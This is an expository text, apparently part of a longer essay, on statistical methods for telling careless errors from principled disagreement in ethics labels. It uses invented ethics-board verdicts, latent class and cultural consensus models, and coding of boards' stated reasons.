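Nobody can observe competence directly, but anyone can count how often two people give the same answer. Persons i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and otherwise they match only by luck:

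P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

With two possible answers, doubling a pair's match rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two people's competences. Three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out their three competences. Each further person adds more pairs than unknowns, so the method then finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. The last step infers the right answers by weighting each person's answers by competence, much as in the worked example with three boards.

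Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from it. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers, missing only a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong. With four of the students, two of them rather weak, it still recovered 37 answers.

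### Testing for a single consensus

With more pairs than unknowns, researchers can test the assumption of one shared set of answers. If it holds, one list of competences should explain the agreement between every pair. Factor analysis estimates such a list, then extracts further patterns from the remaining agreement. The list and each later pattern have an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement they explain. Romney and colleagues accept a single consensus if the first eigenvalue is several times the second, the remaining ones are small and shrink slowly, and nobody has a negative competence. The quiz data easily met these criteria, with eigenvalues of 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96.

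Interview data from a Guatemalan town passed the test for a single shared set of answers on one question and failed it on another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative values on the first.

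Romney and colleagues tested whether the town had two rival theories of hot and cold remedies by repeating the analysis on the twelve people with positive values. Those twelve failed too, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants shared no coherent set of beliefs on the subject. Boards that fail the test may belong to two camps, or each may have its own view. Romney and colleagues add that their theory does not suit data in which each person has an idiosyncratic preference, and some board verdicts may reflect such preferences.

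### Eight boards and six cases

In an invented example, eight boards review the same six cases. Boards 1 to 5 allow delayed consent in emergencies, and Boards 6 to 8 require prior consent. Cases 1 and 2 are ordinary studies that deserve approval on either view, and cases 3 and 4 use delayed consent. Both groups would reject cases 5 and 6. Board 2 misreads case 1 and rejects it.

| Board | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
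|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | **Reject** | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
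| 7 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If only one set of answers can be right, the best choice is to approve cases 1 to 4 and reject the other two. Seven of the 48 verdicts then count as errors: Board 2's slip and the six rejections of cases 3 and 4 by Boards 6 to 8. Those three boards are right on only four cases each, so they look less competent than Board 2, which is right on five even though it is the only careless board.

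But Boards 6, 7 and 8 agree with each other far too often for low competence alone to explain it. A board that is right on four cases out of six has a competence of 1/3, after allowing for lucky guesses. Two such boards should give the same verdict about 56% of the time (1/3 × 1/3 + (1 − 1/9) / 2 = 0.56), whereas these three do so every time.

The eigenvalues reveal the same problem. If each board's match with itself counts as 1, the first three are 5.08, 2.50 and 0.42, so the first is only about twice the second. Without Boards 6 to 8, the first two are 4.51 and 0.49, and the other five boards look like a single group with an occasional slip. (Six cases would be far too few for anyone to trust such figures in practice.)

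A model with two sets of right answers, which differ on cases 3 and 4, can assign one set to Boards 6 to 8 and the other set to the other boards. The only remaining error is then Board 2's rejection of case 1.

### Several groups, each with its own answers

The groups in the example are obvious from the table, but with more boards, more mistakes and missing verdicts, a researcher needs a model that sorts the boards into groups and estimates each group's answers at the same time. Statisticians call this a mixture model because it treats the data as a mixture from several sources, without knowing which source each person belongs to. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, used one to identify cultural consensus and disagreement. Anders and Batchelder (2012) extended cultural consensus theory to several groups for yes-or-no answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014),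 in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a sliding scale.

Each person in these models belongs to exactly one group and tries to give that group's answers. For the sliding-scale version, Anders and colleagues prove that the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three other correlations:

(person i with i's group) × (person j with j's group) × (i's group with j's group)

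When two members belong to the same group, the last term is 1, so they differ only through their own errors. Members of different groups agree less, by an amount that depends on how far apart their groups are.

This makes similar groups hard to find. Suppose one group of boards would approve 70 out of 100 studies, and another would approve the same studies except five that use delayed consent. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.89. If each group has five boards and no board makes mistakes, the first two eigenvalues are about 9.5 and 0.5. These values pass Romney and colleagues' test for a single consensus, so a researcher who relied on the test would count the five principled rejections as errors. Anders and colleagues warn that a group may also be missed if it is much smaller than the largest one.

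### How many groups?

The model cannot simply choose the number of groups that leaves the fewest errors, because adding a group never makes the best fit worse. The eight boards show what happens:

| Number of groups | Best grouping | Errors left | Right answers to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the boards together | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | Boards 1–5; Boards 6–8 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | Boards 1, 3, 4 and 5; Board 2; Boards 6–8 | 0 | 18 |
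| 8 | Each board alone | 0 | 48 |

A model with one group of boards has one set of right answers, so it counts the prior-consent boards' dissent as error. If each board has its own right answers, no verdict can be an error. The model then uses 48 answers to explain 48 verdicts, and would fit just as well if the boards had tossed coins. The model starts to overfit with the third group, which only reclassifies Board 2's error as disagreement. Going from one group to two adds six answers and removes six errors, but going from two to three adds six more answers and removes only one error.

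To choose the number of groups, Anders and colleagues first plot the eigenvalues in order of size and look for the point after which they level off, which suggests a number. They then fit models with about that many groups, use each fitted model to simulate 500 new datasets, and check whether the simulated eigenvalues match the real ones. A model with too few groups will fail to reproduce the larger eigenvalues. They keep the smallest number of groups that passes this check. In a test on simulated answers from three groups of twenty people, models with one or two groups failed and a model with three passed. A model with four also passed, but it left its fourth group empty because the signal was so clear.

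When 66 people rated how important 30 habits were for good health, Anders and colleagues settled on three groups, of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest group considered avoiding genetically modified food of little importance, while the two smaller groups thought it much more important. The evidence favored three groups over two, but not overwhelmingly. Two-group models reproduced the eigenvalues fairly well, although one version failed a separate check on how much the answers varied and another underestimated the second eigenvalue. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the eigenvalues requires the researcher's judgment.

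The number of groups a researcher chooses can determine which ethics labels count as mistakes. If 13 boards form a third group, their verdicts are right by their own standard, but some of those verdicts count as mistakes if the researcher stops at two groups. Researchers could report which labels change when they add or remove a group, and treat those labels as unsettled. Boards in a clearly distinct group may still share a mistake.

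### NUTMEG: groups known in advance

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) models the labels that ordinary people give to texts, such as polite or rude. The researcher supplies each annotator's group, such as an age band or a gender, so the model doesn't have to discover the groups from the votes. The model infers one right label per group for every text. It also estimates each annotator's competence, which is the probability that they give their group's label rather than "spamming", or choosing a label out of habit without regard to the text. NUTMEG therefore removes errors within a group but keeps differences between groups.

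Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew every right answer. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and the rest in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels and five annotations each. The two groups had opposite right answers on some items. As the share of these items grew, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three similar methods got more of the minority's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels and was hardly worse than the other methods on the majority's. When the average rate of spamming rose from 0 to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels fell by about 4%.

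NUTMEG also estimated annotators' competence more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one right label. But when groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did. It could therefore make boards that agree about most studies appear more divided than they are.

Estimating a small group's labels takes many more annotations per item. In a second simulation, the groups had opposite answers on 20% of items and annotators spammed 10% of the time. Five annotations per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when 30% of annotators were in the minority, but even fifteen were not enough when only 10% were. This is mainly because many items never reach a minority annotator. With a 10% minority and five annotations per item, about 59% of items have no annotation from the minority.

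The 92% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups agreed on 80% of the items. A model that gave the majority's right answers for both groups would have scored 80% on the minority's. Accuracy was probably lower on the disputed items, which are the ones that matter for ethics labels.

The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had given their gender, age, race and education. They trained language models on labels from NUTMEG, labels from simpler methods and the raw ratings, then compared the models' predictions with the label distributions of held-out annotators. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness.

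Annotators had different standards for what is offensive, but their ratings did not seem to vary systematically with age or gender. Some objected to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word, and others excused an unkind one because they took it for sarcasm.

The same could easily happen with boards. A researcher might know whether each board is urban or rural, but Klitzman's interviewees could not give one clear example of two communities with different values. Suppose that Boards 1, 2 and 6 of the eight in the example are urban and the rest are rural. Most boards in each group would approve cases 1 to 4, so both groups would get the same right answers, and all six principled rejections would again count as errors. The useful grouping is by views on consent, which administrative records are unlikely to contain. NUTMEG can also use groups that another program infers from the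 annotators' behaviour, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this, and it would again raise the question of how many groups there are.

### Learning each annotator's habits

Some models go further and describe each annotator separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, June 2026) presents one for 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had marked for moral content. For each of five moral values, the model predicts whether a particular annotator would mark a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the opposing vice (harm) or neither.

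The language model BERT first turns the tweet into a list of numbers that represents its content. The simpler version of Ren and colleagues' model uses these numbers to compute one score for each of the three answers, and an "annotator layer" then adjusts the scores by the annotator's general tendency to give each answer. This layer adds only 69 numbers, three for each of the 23 annotators. In the fuller version, each annotator has a separate set of weights, so the model can represent two people responding differently to the same features of a tweet.

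They compared both versions with an ordinary BERT model that doesn't use the annotator's identity. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a label or adds a wrong one. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Purity | Authority | Loyalty | Care | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 56.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| With each annotator's tendencies | 62.7 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
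| With separate weights for each annotator | 72.9 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 72.8 |

Some improvement is unsurprising, because a model that gives one answer per tweet must mispredict at least one annotator's label whenever the annotators disagree. Still, a gain of ten points on tweets the model had not seen in training is good evidence that much of the disagreement is stable rather than random.

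Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement reflects the subjectivity of the task and is a learnable feature rather than noise. But a mistake can be as learnable as a moral view. If a board always skips the appendices, a good enough model will learn to predict its verdicts on studies with important appendices. Ren and colleagues' model doesn't include a right answer for any group or person, so it can't represent an error. It is close to the model with eight groups for eight boards, except that it has to predict verdicts on new cases rather than just memorize the old ones.

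It's also unclear how much of what the model learns is moral. Ren and colleagues replaced the tendencies that the simpler version had learned with a count of how often each annotator used each label, relative to everyone else, and performance was about the same. They argue that the learned tendencies still contain something extra, because the two sets of numbers differ considerably. Even so, most of the simpler version's success could come from some people marking many more tweets than others, which would be equivalent to some boards being more severe than others.

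Ren and colleagues also used both versions to predict a single label per tweet. They had each version predict all 23 annotators' answers, averaged the probabilities and chose the most probable answer, which they compared with a label that combined the actual annotations. The simpler version performed about as well as an ordinary BERT model trained directly on the combined labels. The fuller version, with separate weights, was substantially worse, especially on the values where it had predicted individuals so well.

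Ren and colleagues explain this result by noting that each annotator had seen only about a seventh of the tweets, and different clusters of annotators had worked on different topics. The model therefore had to guess how people would respond to tweets unlike any they had labelled. The comparison may also be a little unfair, since most tweets had only three or four real annotations, and the majority might have been different if all 23 people had labelled them. Nobody can check this with the existing data, and Ren and colleagues accept that their model has no good way to produce combined labels. Anyone who needs a single answer key for testing an AI system would have to get it another way.

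### What boards would have to supply

These models work only if boards judge many of the same cases and several boards share each outlook. Anders and colleagues found that their model could recover groups with as few as six members if everyone answered 30 questions, or with 25 members if everyone answered nine. Their participants answered on a sliding scale, which gives more information than a choice between approving and rejecting, so board verdicts would probably require larger groups or more cases.

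Two groups of six boards, with every board reviewing the same 30 studies, would produce 360 reviews. At the English rate of forty minutes a study, that is 240 hours of meetings. Each board reviews about six studies a month, so the 30 studies would fill its meetings for five months. The alternative, with 25 boards per group and nine studies, would need 50 of England's 67 boards. Angell and colleagues had only three boards, so splitting them into two groups would have left one group with a single board.

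Rare views are even harder to find. If one board in twenty insists on prior consent, England has about three such boards, half the number that Anders and colleagues' model needed even with the more informative answers. Most shared cases also wouldn't help to find them, because boards that disagree about consent would give the same verdict on a routine study, such as a questionnaire about breakfast. If delayed consent comes up in one study out of twenty, only one or two of 30 ordinary applications will involve it.

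*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends cultural consensus theory partly to cope with sparse data, but no model can learn a board's view of delayed consent from studies that don't involve delayed consent. Researchers would do better to write short cases that vary only the timing of consent and send them to as many boards as possible. They could also collect a private verdict from each member before the meeting. Twelve boards of up to eighteen people might then provide about 200 verdicts on each case instead of twelve, and these could reveal a minority view shared by members of several boards. However, a board's decision may differ from its members' private verdicts after they have talked.

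A board that is alone in its view would still be a problem, because a researcher could not tell from a single round of verdicts which of its rejections follow from its principles and which are mistakes. With no other board in its group for comparison, the researcher would have to ask it to judge the same cases again and compare the two sets of verdicts.

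## Why votes alone cannot separate error from disagreement

Even when boards share plenty of cases, their votes may not show whether a lone dissenter is careless or principled. Suppose three boards judge the same 100 studies, with these results:

| Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Approve | 42 |
| Approve | Approve | Reject | 18 |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | 40 |

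Dawid and Skene's model, which infers error rates from patterns of votes, fits this table exactly. It estimates that 60 studies are approvable, that Boards 1 and 2 never make mistakes, and that Board 3 wrongly rejects 18 of the 60, or 30%. At those rates, all three boards would approve 42% of studies (0.6 × 0.7), Board 3 alone would reject 18% (0.6 × 0.3), and all three would reject the other 40%.

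If the boards make their mistakes independently, no other error rates fit the votes as well, except the mirror-image rates that label switching produces. Another 100,000 studies with the same pattern of votes would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

### Two histories of the same table

Board 3 may share the other boards' standards but apply them carelessly. Its meetings run late, its members skim the protocols, and they reject three in ten approvable studies for faults the studies don't have.

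Or Board 3 may insist on prior consent, which 18 of the 60 studies don't obtain, and may read every protocol carefully and apply that standard correctly.

Board 3 is equally likely to be the only board to reject a study in both histories. If the board is careless, the probability is the share of approvable studies (0.6) times the chance of a slip (0.3). If it is strict, the probability is 0.6 times the share of those studies that fail the stricter standard (also 0.3), since the board always rejects them. The 0.3 describes the board's attention in the first history and the studies in the second, but the model represents both with one number. A second review of the same studies might help, since a careless board would probably reject different ones.

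A researcher who has the case descriptions as well as the votes could check what the 18 studies have in common. If they all use delayed consent and the other 42 don't, random carelessness is a poor explanation. But Board 3 might still mistakenly believe that the law forbids delayed consent, in which case it would reject the same 18 studies as a board that objects on principle.

### What the 30% measures

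A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single value for each of its parameters. If the boards make mistakes independently and do better than chance, Dawid and Skene's model is identifiable here, and Board 3's rate is 30%. But the votes cannot establish whether that is a rate of mistakes or of principled objections.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, makes a similar distinction between the category that a model infers and the true category that the researcher cares about. He divides the total error in an estimated error rate into three parts:

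estimated rate − true rate = sampling error + non-sampling error + invalidity

Sampling error comes from having too few cases. Non-sampling error includes using the wrong model or choosing cases badly. Invalidity is the part that arises because the model's category isn't the true one, and more cases do not reduce it. If prior consent really is required, Board 3 made no mistakes, and all 30 percentage points are invalidity.

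Spencer's main example is the jury trial. Suppose a man committed a burglary but the prosecution can't prove it. Acquitting him is correct under the rules of evidence but wrong about what he did, so someone has to choose a definition of "correct" before calculating the jury's error rate. Ethics boards face the same choice between what the code permits and what is morally acceptable. In the burglary case, at least, a confession or a fingerprint might reveal the facts.

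Spencer also builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to explain why these models tend to overstate the accuracy of juries, medical tests and other classifiers. One condition of this explanation is that the true category adds no information about the votes once the model's category is known. If Board 3's standard is correct, this condition fails because Board 3 rejected exactly the studies that the model misclassified, and the model then understates Board 3's accuracy.

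### Blocs

Carelessness would be a less likely explanation for Board 3's votes if more boards voted the same way. Suppose four more boards review the 100 studies, and two vote exactly as Board 3 did and two as Boards 1 and 2 did. Three careless boards would almost never reject the same 18 studies by chance. The votes include 54 mistakes (three boards times 18 rejections) under a model with one set of right answers, and none under a model with two sets.

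The three boards may have voted together for any of several reasons. They may all believe that nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it. They may have taken a training course whose teacher advised against delayed consent, and followed the advice without thinking much about it. Or the lawyer who advises all three may have misread the law, in which case one mistake explains all 54 rejections, and the boards might reverse them if they got correct advice. The model with two sets of right answers would still treat the lawyer's mistake as a legitimate second standard.

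Chew and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for like-minded annotators. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, and later judged whether their own and each other's labels made sense. Some pairs of annotators endorsed each other's labels more often than their individual habits would predict, and others less often. Chew and colleagues treat this as evidence of different legitimate interpretations, but not as proof. Two people may agree because they use the same poor shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, and experts may form one group while novices form another.

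### Shared mistakes

The 82 unanimous verdicts could also include mistakes. If all three boards relied on the same outdated safety limit, ten of the 42 studies they approved might be dangerous. The table would be the same, and so would kappa and any other measure of agreement. Dawid and Skene's model would still put the probability that each of the ten is approvable at 1.

Medical researchers have measured this problem by comparing a model's estimates with a gold standard, a reference accurate enough to treat as the truth. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, used the results of three hearing tests on 666 people. They first applied the model without the gold standard, then checked its estimates:

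| Test | False alarms: model | False alarms: actual | Misses: model | Misses: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

The model greatly underestimated every error rate. Of the 207 people in whom all three tests indicated a hearing impairment, the model estimated that 99% had one, but 63% did. Of the 162 people in whom no test indicated an impairment, it estimated that about 1% had one, but 23% did.

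The model went wrong because the tests tended to make mistakes on the same people, and the model treats any agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. In the formula Pepe and Janes derive, as in the earlier example with three boards, a board's estimated accuracy rises when it agrees more with either of the others and falls when the other two agree more with each other. So if Boards 1 and 2 agree partly because they share a lawyer, they can look more accurate than they are and make Board 3 look less accurate.

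### Different models, same fit

Pepe and Janes could test the independence assumption only because they had the gold standard. With only the three tests, the model has just enough information to estimate its unknown numbers, so it can usually fit the data perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. Using the gold standard, they compared the tests separately among people with and without an impairment and found strong evidence against independence.

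A model that allows shared mistakes can fit the three boards' votes just as well. Suppose that only 42 studies are approvable, that Board 3 is always right, and that Boards 1 and 2 always make their mistakes together:

| | Independent mistakes | Boards 1 and 2 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvable studies | 60 | 42 |
| Non-approvable studies that Boards 1 and 2 approve | 0 of 40 (0%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
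| Approvable studies that Board 3 rejects | 18 of 60 (30%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Both models reproduce all 100 sets of votes, so the votes alone cannot rule out either one. Dawid and Skene's model rules out the second explanation only because it assumes that boards make mistakes independently. If Boards 1 and 2 had made those mistakes independently, they should have disagreed on about 25 studies, but they never did.

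Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem for medical tests. Estimates of error rates can be biased if the model assumes the wrong kind of dependence, and with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which kind is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. This limit matters for ethics labels because few ethics datasets have ten boards judging the same cases.

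A fourth board makes it possible to look for signs of dependence, but those signs can be misleading. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, of which only Tests 1 and 2 made related mistakes. They created 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings, then used a standard check for pairs of tests whose agreement the model can't explain. The check flagged the correct pair in only 12.1% of cases and wrongly flagged Tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

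This probably happens because the model fits the strong agreement between Tests 1 and 2 by estimating that both are accurate. Its estimates of the truth then follow those two tests, leaving some of the agreement between Tests 3 and 4 unexplained. The check worked better when Tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other pair. If two boards shared a mistake about the law, a researcher using this method might well blame the two boards that had avoided it.

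It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of related errors and cites earlier work in which the assumption was reasonable or its failure did little harm. Laboratories that test for the same gene variant may well make unrelated errors. Ethics boards have more opportunities to make the same error, because all the English boards work under one national authority and a mistake in its guidance could mislead them all.

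The published version of Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that assumptions about dependence need support from a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the test results arise. Researchers might learn a lot about how ethics boards reach their verdicts, but they have no agreed definition of "approvable" for studies like the 18 that Board 3 rejected.

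### Adding facts about the boards

Researchers can improve the model by adding covariates, which are known facts about the boards or the cases, such as each board's location and its members' professions and training. Suppose boards whose members took a certain course reject 30% of the studies the model classifies as approvable, while other boards reject 5%. The course is then a plausible cause of the difference, especially if the boards did not choose whether to take it.

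The difference in votes between trained and untrained boards would be the same whether the course taught members to notice a real danger, to value prior consent more highly, or to misread the law. Somebody would have to look at the course materials to find out which. Anyone who uses a model that automatically adjusts for the effect of the course is assuming that the untrained boards have the right standard.

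Covariates can also supply missing statistical information, but using them requires further assumptions. Spencer describes an analysis of 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, in which judges recorded the verdicts they would have given. The researchers used Hui and Walter's two-group design and treated the two crimes as the groups, which meant assuming that error rates were the same for both crimes. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They also estimated that judges would have convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 points, so this estimate was almost worthless.

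Spencer doubts the assumption of equal error rates because the strength of the evidence varies between trials. His own analysis of 271 trials from 2000 and 2001 added judges' and juries' ratings of the evidence. He estimated that judges would have convicted 37% of the defendants the model classed as not guilty, and that juries did convict 25% of them. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the trials were different. The ratings also came from the same people as the verdicts, so a judge who misunderstood the evidence might get both wrong.

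### Adding prior beliefs

A researcher could instead use an informative prior, which favors some explanations over others. Suppose she thinks Board 3 is four times as likely to be careless as to have a stricter standard. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the votes are if the board is careless than if it has a stricter standard. The votes are equally likely either way, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, even after 100,000 studies.

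Votes alone also cannot show whether mistakes were independent or shared if both explanations predict the same frequencies. A prior can settle these questions only by building in the researcher's view, which her readers may not share. Assuming that boards are usually competent favors neither side, because if each of the 18 studies has one right answer, either Board 3 or the other two boards must be wrong about them.

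A prior can be useful if it rests on separate evidence. If an auditor had compared 100 of Board 3's earlier letters with the protocols and found only one misreading, the researcher would have good reason to doubt that the board is careless. But an auditor who shares the board's mistaken view of the law would miss that error every time.

### Adding cases with agreed answers

The most promising addition is to mix a set of seeded cases, whose right answers researchers have agreed in advance, into a board's ordinary cases. The medical equivalent is to apply the gold standard to some of the patients. According to the NIH, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) found that checking even a small percentage of cases this way made estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about dependence between raters.

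A seeded case for an ethics board could be a study with a plain factual flaw, such as a dose above the safe limit, or a sound study that meets every requirement, including prior consent. Suppose Board 3 receives 20 sound studies and approves them all. If it randomly rejected 30% of approvable studies, the chance of approving all 20 would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. Random carelessness would then be a poor explanation for its 18 rejections, provided the seeded studies were as hard to read as the others and the board didn't recognize them as a test.

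Seeded cases can also reveal shared mistakes. Boards 1 and 2 might each miss the dangerous dose in six of 20 flawed studies. If their mistakes are independent, they should both miss it in about two of those studies. If they miss it in the same six, they probably share a blind spot. At forty minutes a study, a set of 20 sound and 20 flawed cases would take each board nearly 27 hours, or more than six months of meetings if it reviewed nothing else. Shorter cases would take less time, but they would test how boards read summaries rather than full protocols.

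The main difficulty is choosing the answers for the seeded cases. An expert can show that a dose is too high by pointing to the safe limit. But if a panel agrees that delayed consent is acceptable, its members may agree because they share the values or training of Boards 1 and 2. Adding ten such studies to the seeded set with the answer "approve" would make Board 3 look unreliable, while a panel that insisted on prior consent would make Boards 1 and 2 look unreliable. Leaving these studies out avoids imposing either view, but then the seeded cases don't directly test the disputed verdicts.

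Board 3 could get every seeded case right and still have misread the law on delayed consent. To find out, a researcher could start with the 18 letters in which the board explained its rejections.

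## Checking the reasons boards give

Board 3 rejected 18 studies that Boards 1 and 2 approved, and nobody could tell from the votes whether it was careless, principled or wrong about the law. Its letters to the researchers might help. Suppose they give these reasons:

| Reason in the letter | Letters | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers never ask for consent | 3 | The consent plan is on a page that the board seems to have missed |
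| The law forbids delayed consent | 5 | The law permits it in emergencies |
| Nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it | 9 | Nothing in the protocol or the law contradicts this |
| The consent arrangements are unsatisfactory | 1 | The reason is too vague to check |

A researcher who trusted the letters could divide the 30% error rate that Dawid and Skene's model estimated for Board 3 by reason. Eight of the 18 rejections are based on errors of fact or law (13 percentage points), nine on a moral objection (15 points), and one on a reason that nobody can classify (2 points).

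Correcting the eight errors might not change any of the 18 labels. If the members believe that nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it, they would probably reject the five emergency studies even after a lawyer explained the law. They may have cited the law only because it seemed easier to defend than a principle.

### From letters to codes

Social scientists call this kind of work content analysis. A coder splits each letter or set of minutes into comments and codes each one by subject, such as consent or data security. These codes are enough to count how often boards raise each subject. To find errors, the coder must also check factual claims against the case file and claims about rules against the rules, then decide what kind of error or disagreement each comment represents.

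A board's reasons are easiest to check when the rule is exact. American regulations determine which studies need review by a full board, and federal officials publish decision charts for applying them. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, compared the charts with the level of review that 313 approved protocols had received. Agreement was 97.8% for the 140 protocols that had gone to a full board. A coder needs little judgment to use such a chart, but can't use one to decide whether a risk is reasonable.

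It is harder to find out whether a verdict depended on a particular comment. A letter may list twenty comments without ranking them. In English minutes, Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason why boards that recorded similar discussions gave different opinions.

Separating paperwork problems from ethical ones helps a little. In *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016) sorted the issues in British boards' letters and minutes into document issues (such as errors in consent forms), ethical issues (such as confidentiality and participants' safety) and study issues (such as research methods and whether the benefits justify the risks). A provisional opinion that lists only document issues is poor evidence of moral doubt about the study. In 2015, British boards gave provisional opinions on 71% of the applications that went to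 a full meeting, and approved 99.9% of those after the researchers revised them. The researchers could evidently fix or explain most of the problems.

Members of the research team usually do the coding. In Dixon-Woods and colleagues' study, one researcher coded all the documents, and an independent coder then coded a random sample of 22 applications without seeing the first coder's work. They found only minor inconsistencies and settled them by discussion.

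A sample of that size could easily miss disagreement about a rare code, and errors may well be rare. Suppose two coders classify 100 comments. Each marks ten as errors, but they agree on only six of the ten. They classify 92 comments the same way, but chance alone would produce 82 matches, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Despite this high overall agreement, they disagree about eight of the 14 comments that at least one coder marked as an error. Researchers should therefore report agreement on errors separately, because comments marked as errors may lead someone to change a label.

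Coders can also agree because they share the same values. If both think delayed consent is obviously fine, both may record a principled objection to it as a misunderstanding of the rules. UMass Medical School's *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, a codebook for transcripts of American board meetings, keeps the coder's opinion visible by using one code for coercion that the speaker identifies and another for coercion that only the coder recognizes. In an example of the first, a reviewer finds the word "volunteer" on a consent form "a little bit coercive", and the coder records this as the reviewer's reason even if it seems odd. In the example of the second, a board member complains that a consent form keeps calling an experimental drug a treatment, which is "promising too much". The member doesn't mention coercion, and another coder might call this exaggeration.

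Researchers looking for errors could divide the work similarly. One coder could record what the board claimed, and another, who doesn't know the verdict, could check the claim. When the check involves a moral judgment, the researchers could recruit coders who disagree about the moral question and count a comment as an error only if coders on both sides consider it one.

### Eighteen Australian boards

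In *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks*, the Australian researchers Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025) collected reasons from real boards on a question that divides the boards. They invented an application to reuse data from an old trial. In the invented trial, set in 2018, doctors resuscitated very preterm babies with either room air or 40% oxygen, and researchers later asked the mothers about their quality of life. A second team now wants each family's data, without names, to combine with data from other trials and study how parents of such babies fare.

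Warren and colleagues wrote two versions. In version A, the trial's participants could agree to the use of their information in future related studies. In version B, the original consent form did not mention future studies, so the investigator asked the board to waive consent. They invited all 188 registered Australian boards with accessible contact details. Thirty-four agreed to take part and received the two versions alternately, but only 18 returned a review.

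| Version | Approve | Reject | Ask for changes or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consent to related research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: no mention of future research | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A majority vote would label version B "ask for changes" and give version A no label. CT:IQ, the clinical trials group behind the exercise, claims in its executive summary, *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks*, that boards were "significantly less likely" to approve sharing outright when the original form did not mention it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If the version made no difference, both approvals would still come from the six version A boards about 10% of the time. Also, 11 version A boards dropped out, compared with 5 version B boards.

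Warren and colleagues took some of their codes from Trace and Kolstoe and others from the National Statement, Australia's guidelines on research ethics, and added more as they read. One of them made sure that every comment had a code, and the other two then reviewed the coding. They do not report an agreement statistic. Reviewing existing codes is also a weaker check than coding the comments independently, because the reviewer has already seen an answer.

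The boards' records contained 47 themes, only 11 of which appeared in at least half of the records. Boards that raised the same theme did not always agree about it. For example, 35% of their comments on whether the data could identify anyone accepted the investigator's claim that it could not, and 35% disputed that claim.

The boards also said how confident they were that other boards would reach the same decision. Those that approved tended to be more confident than those that rejected, although only two of the 18 boards approved and only four rejected. Boards may be bad at judging how unusual their decisions are.

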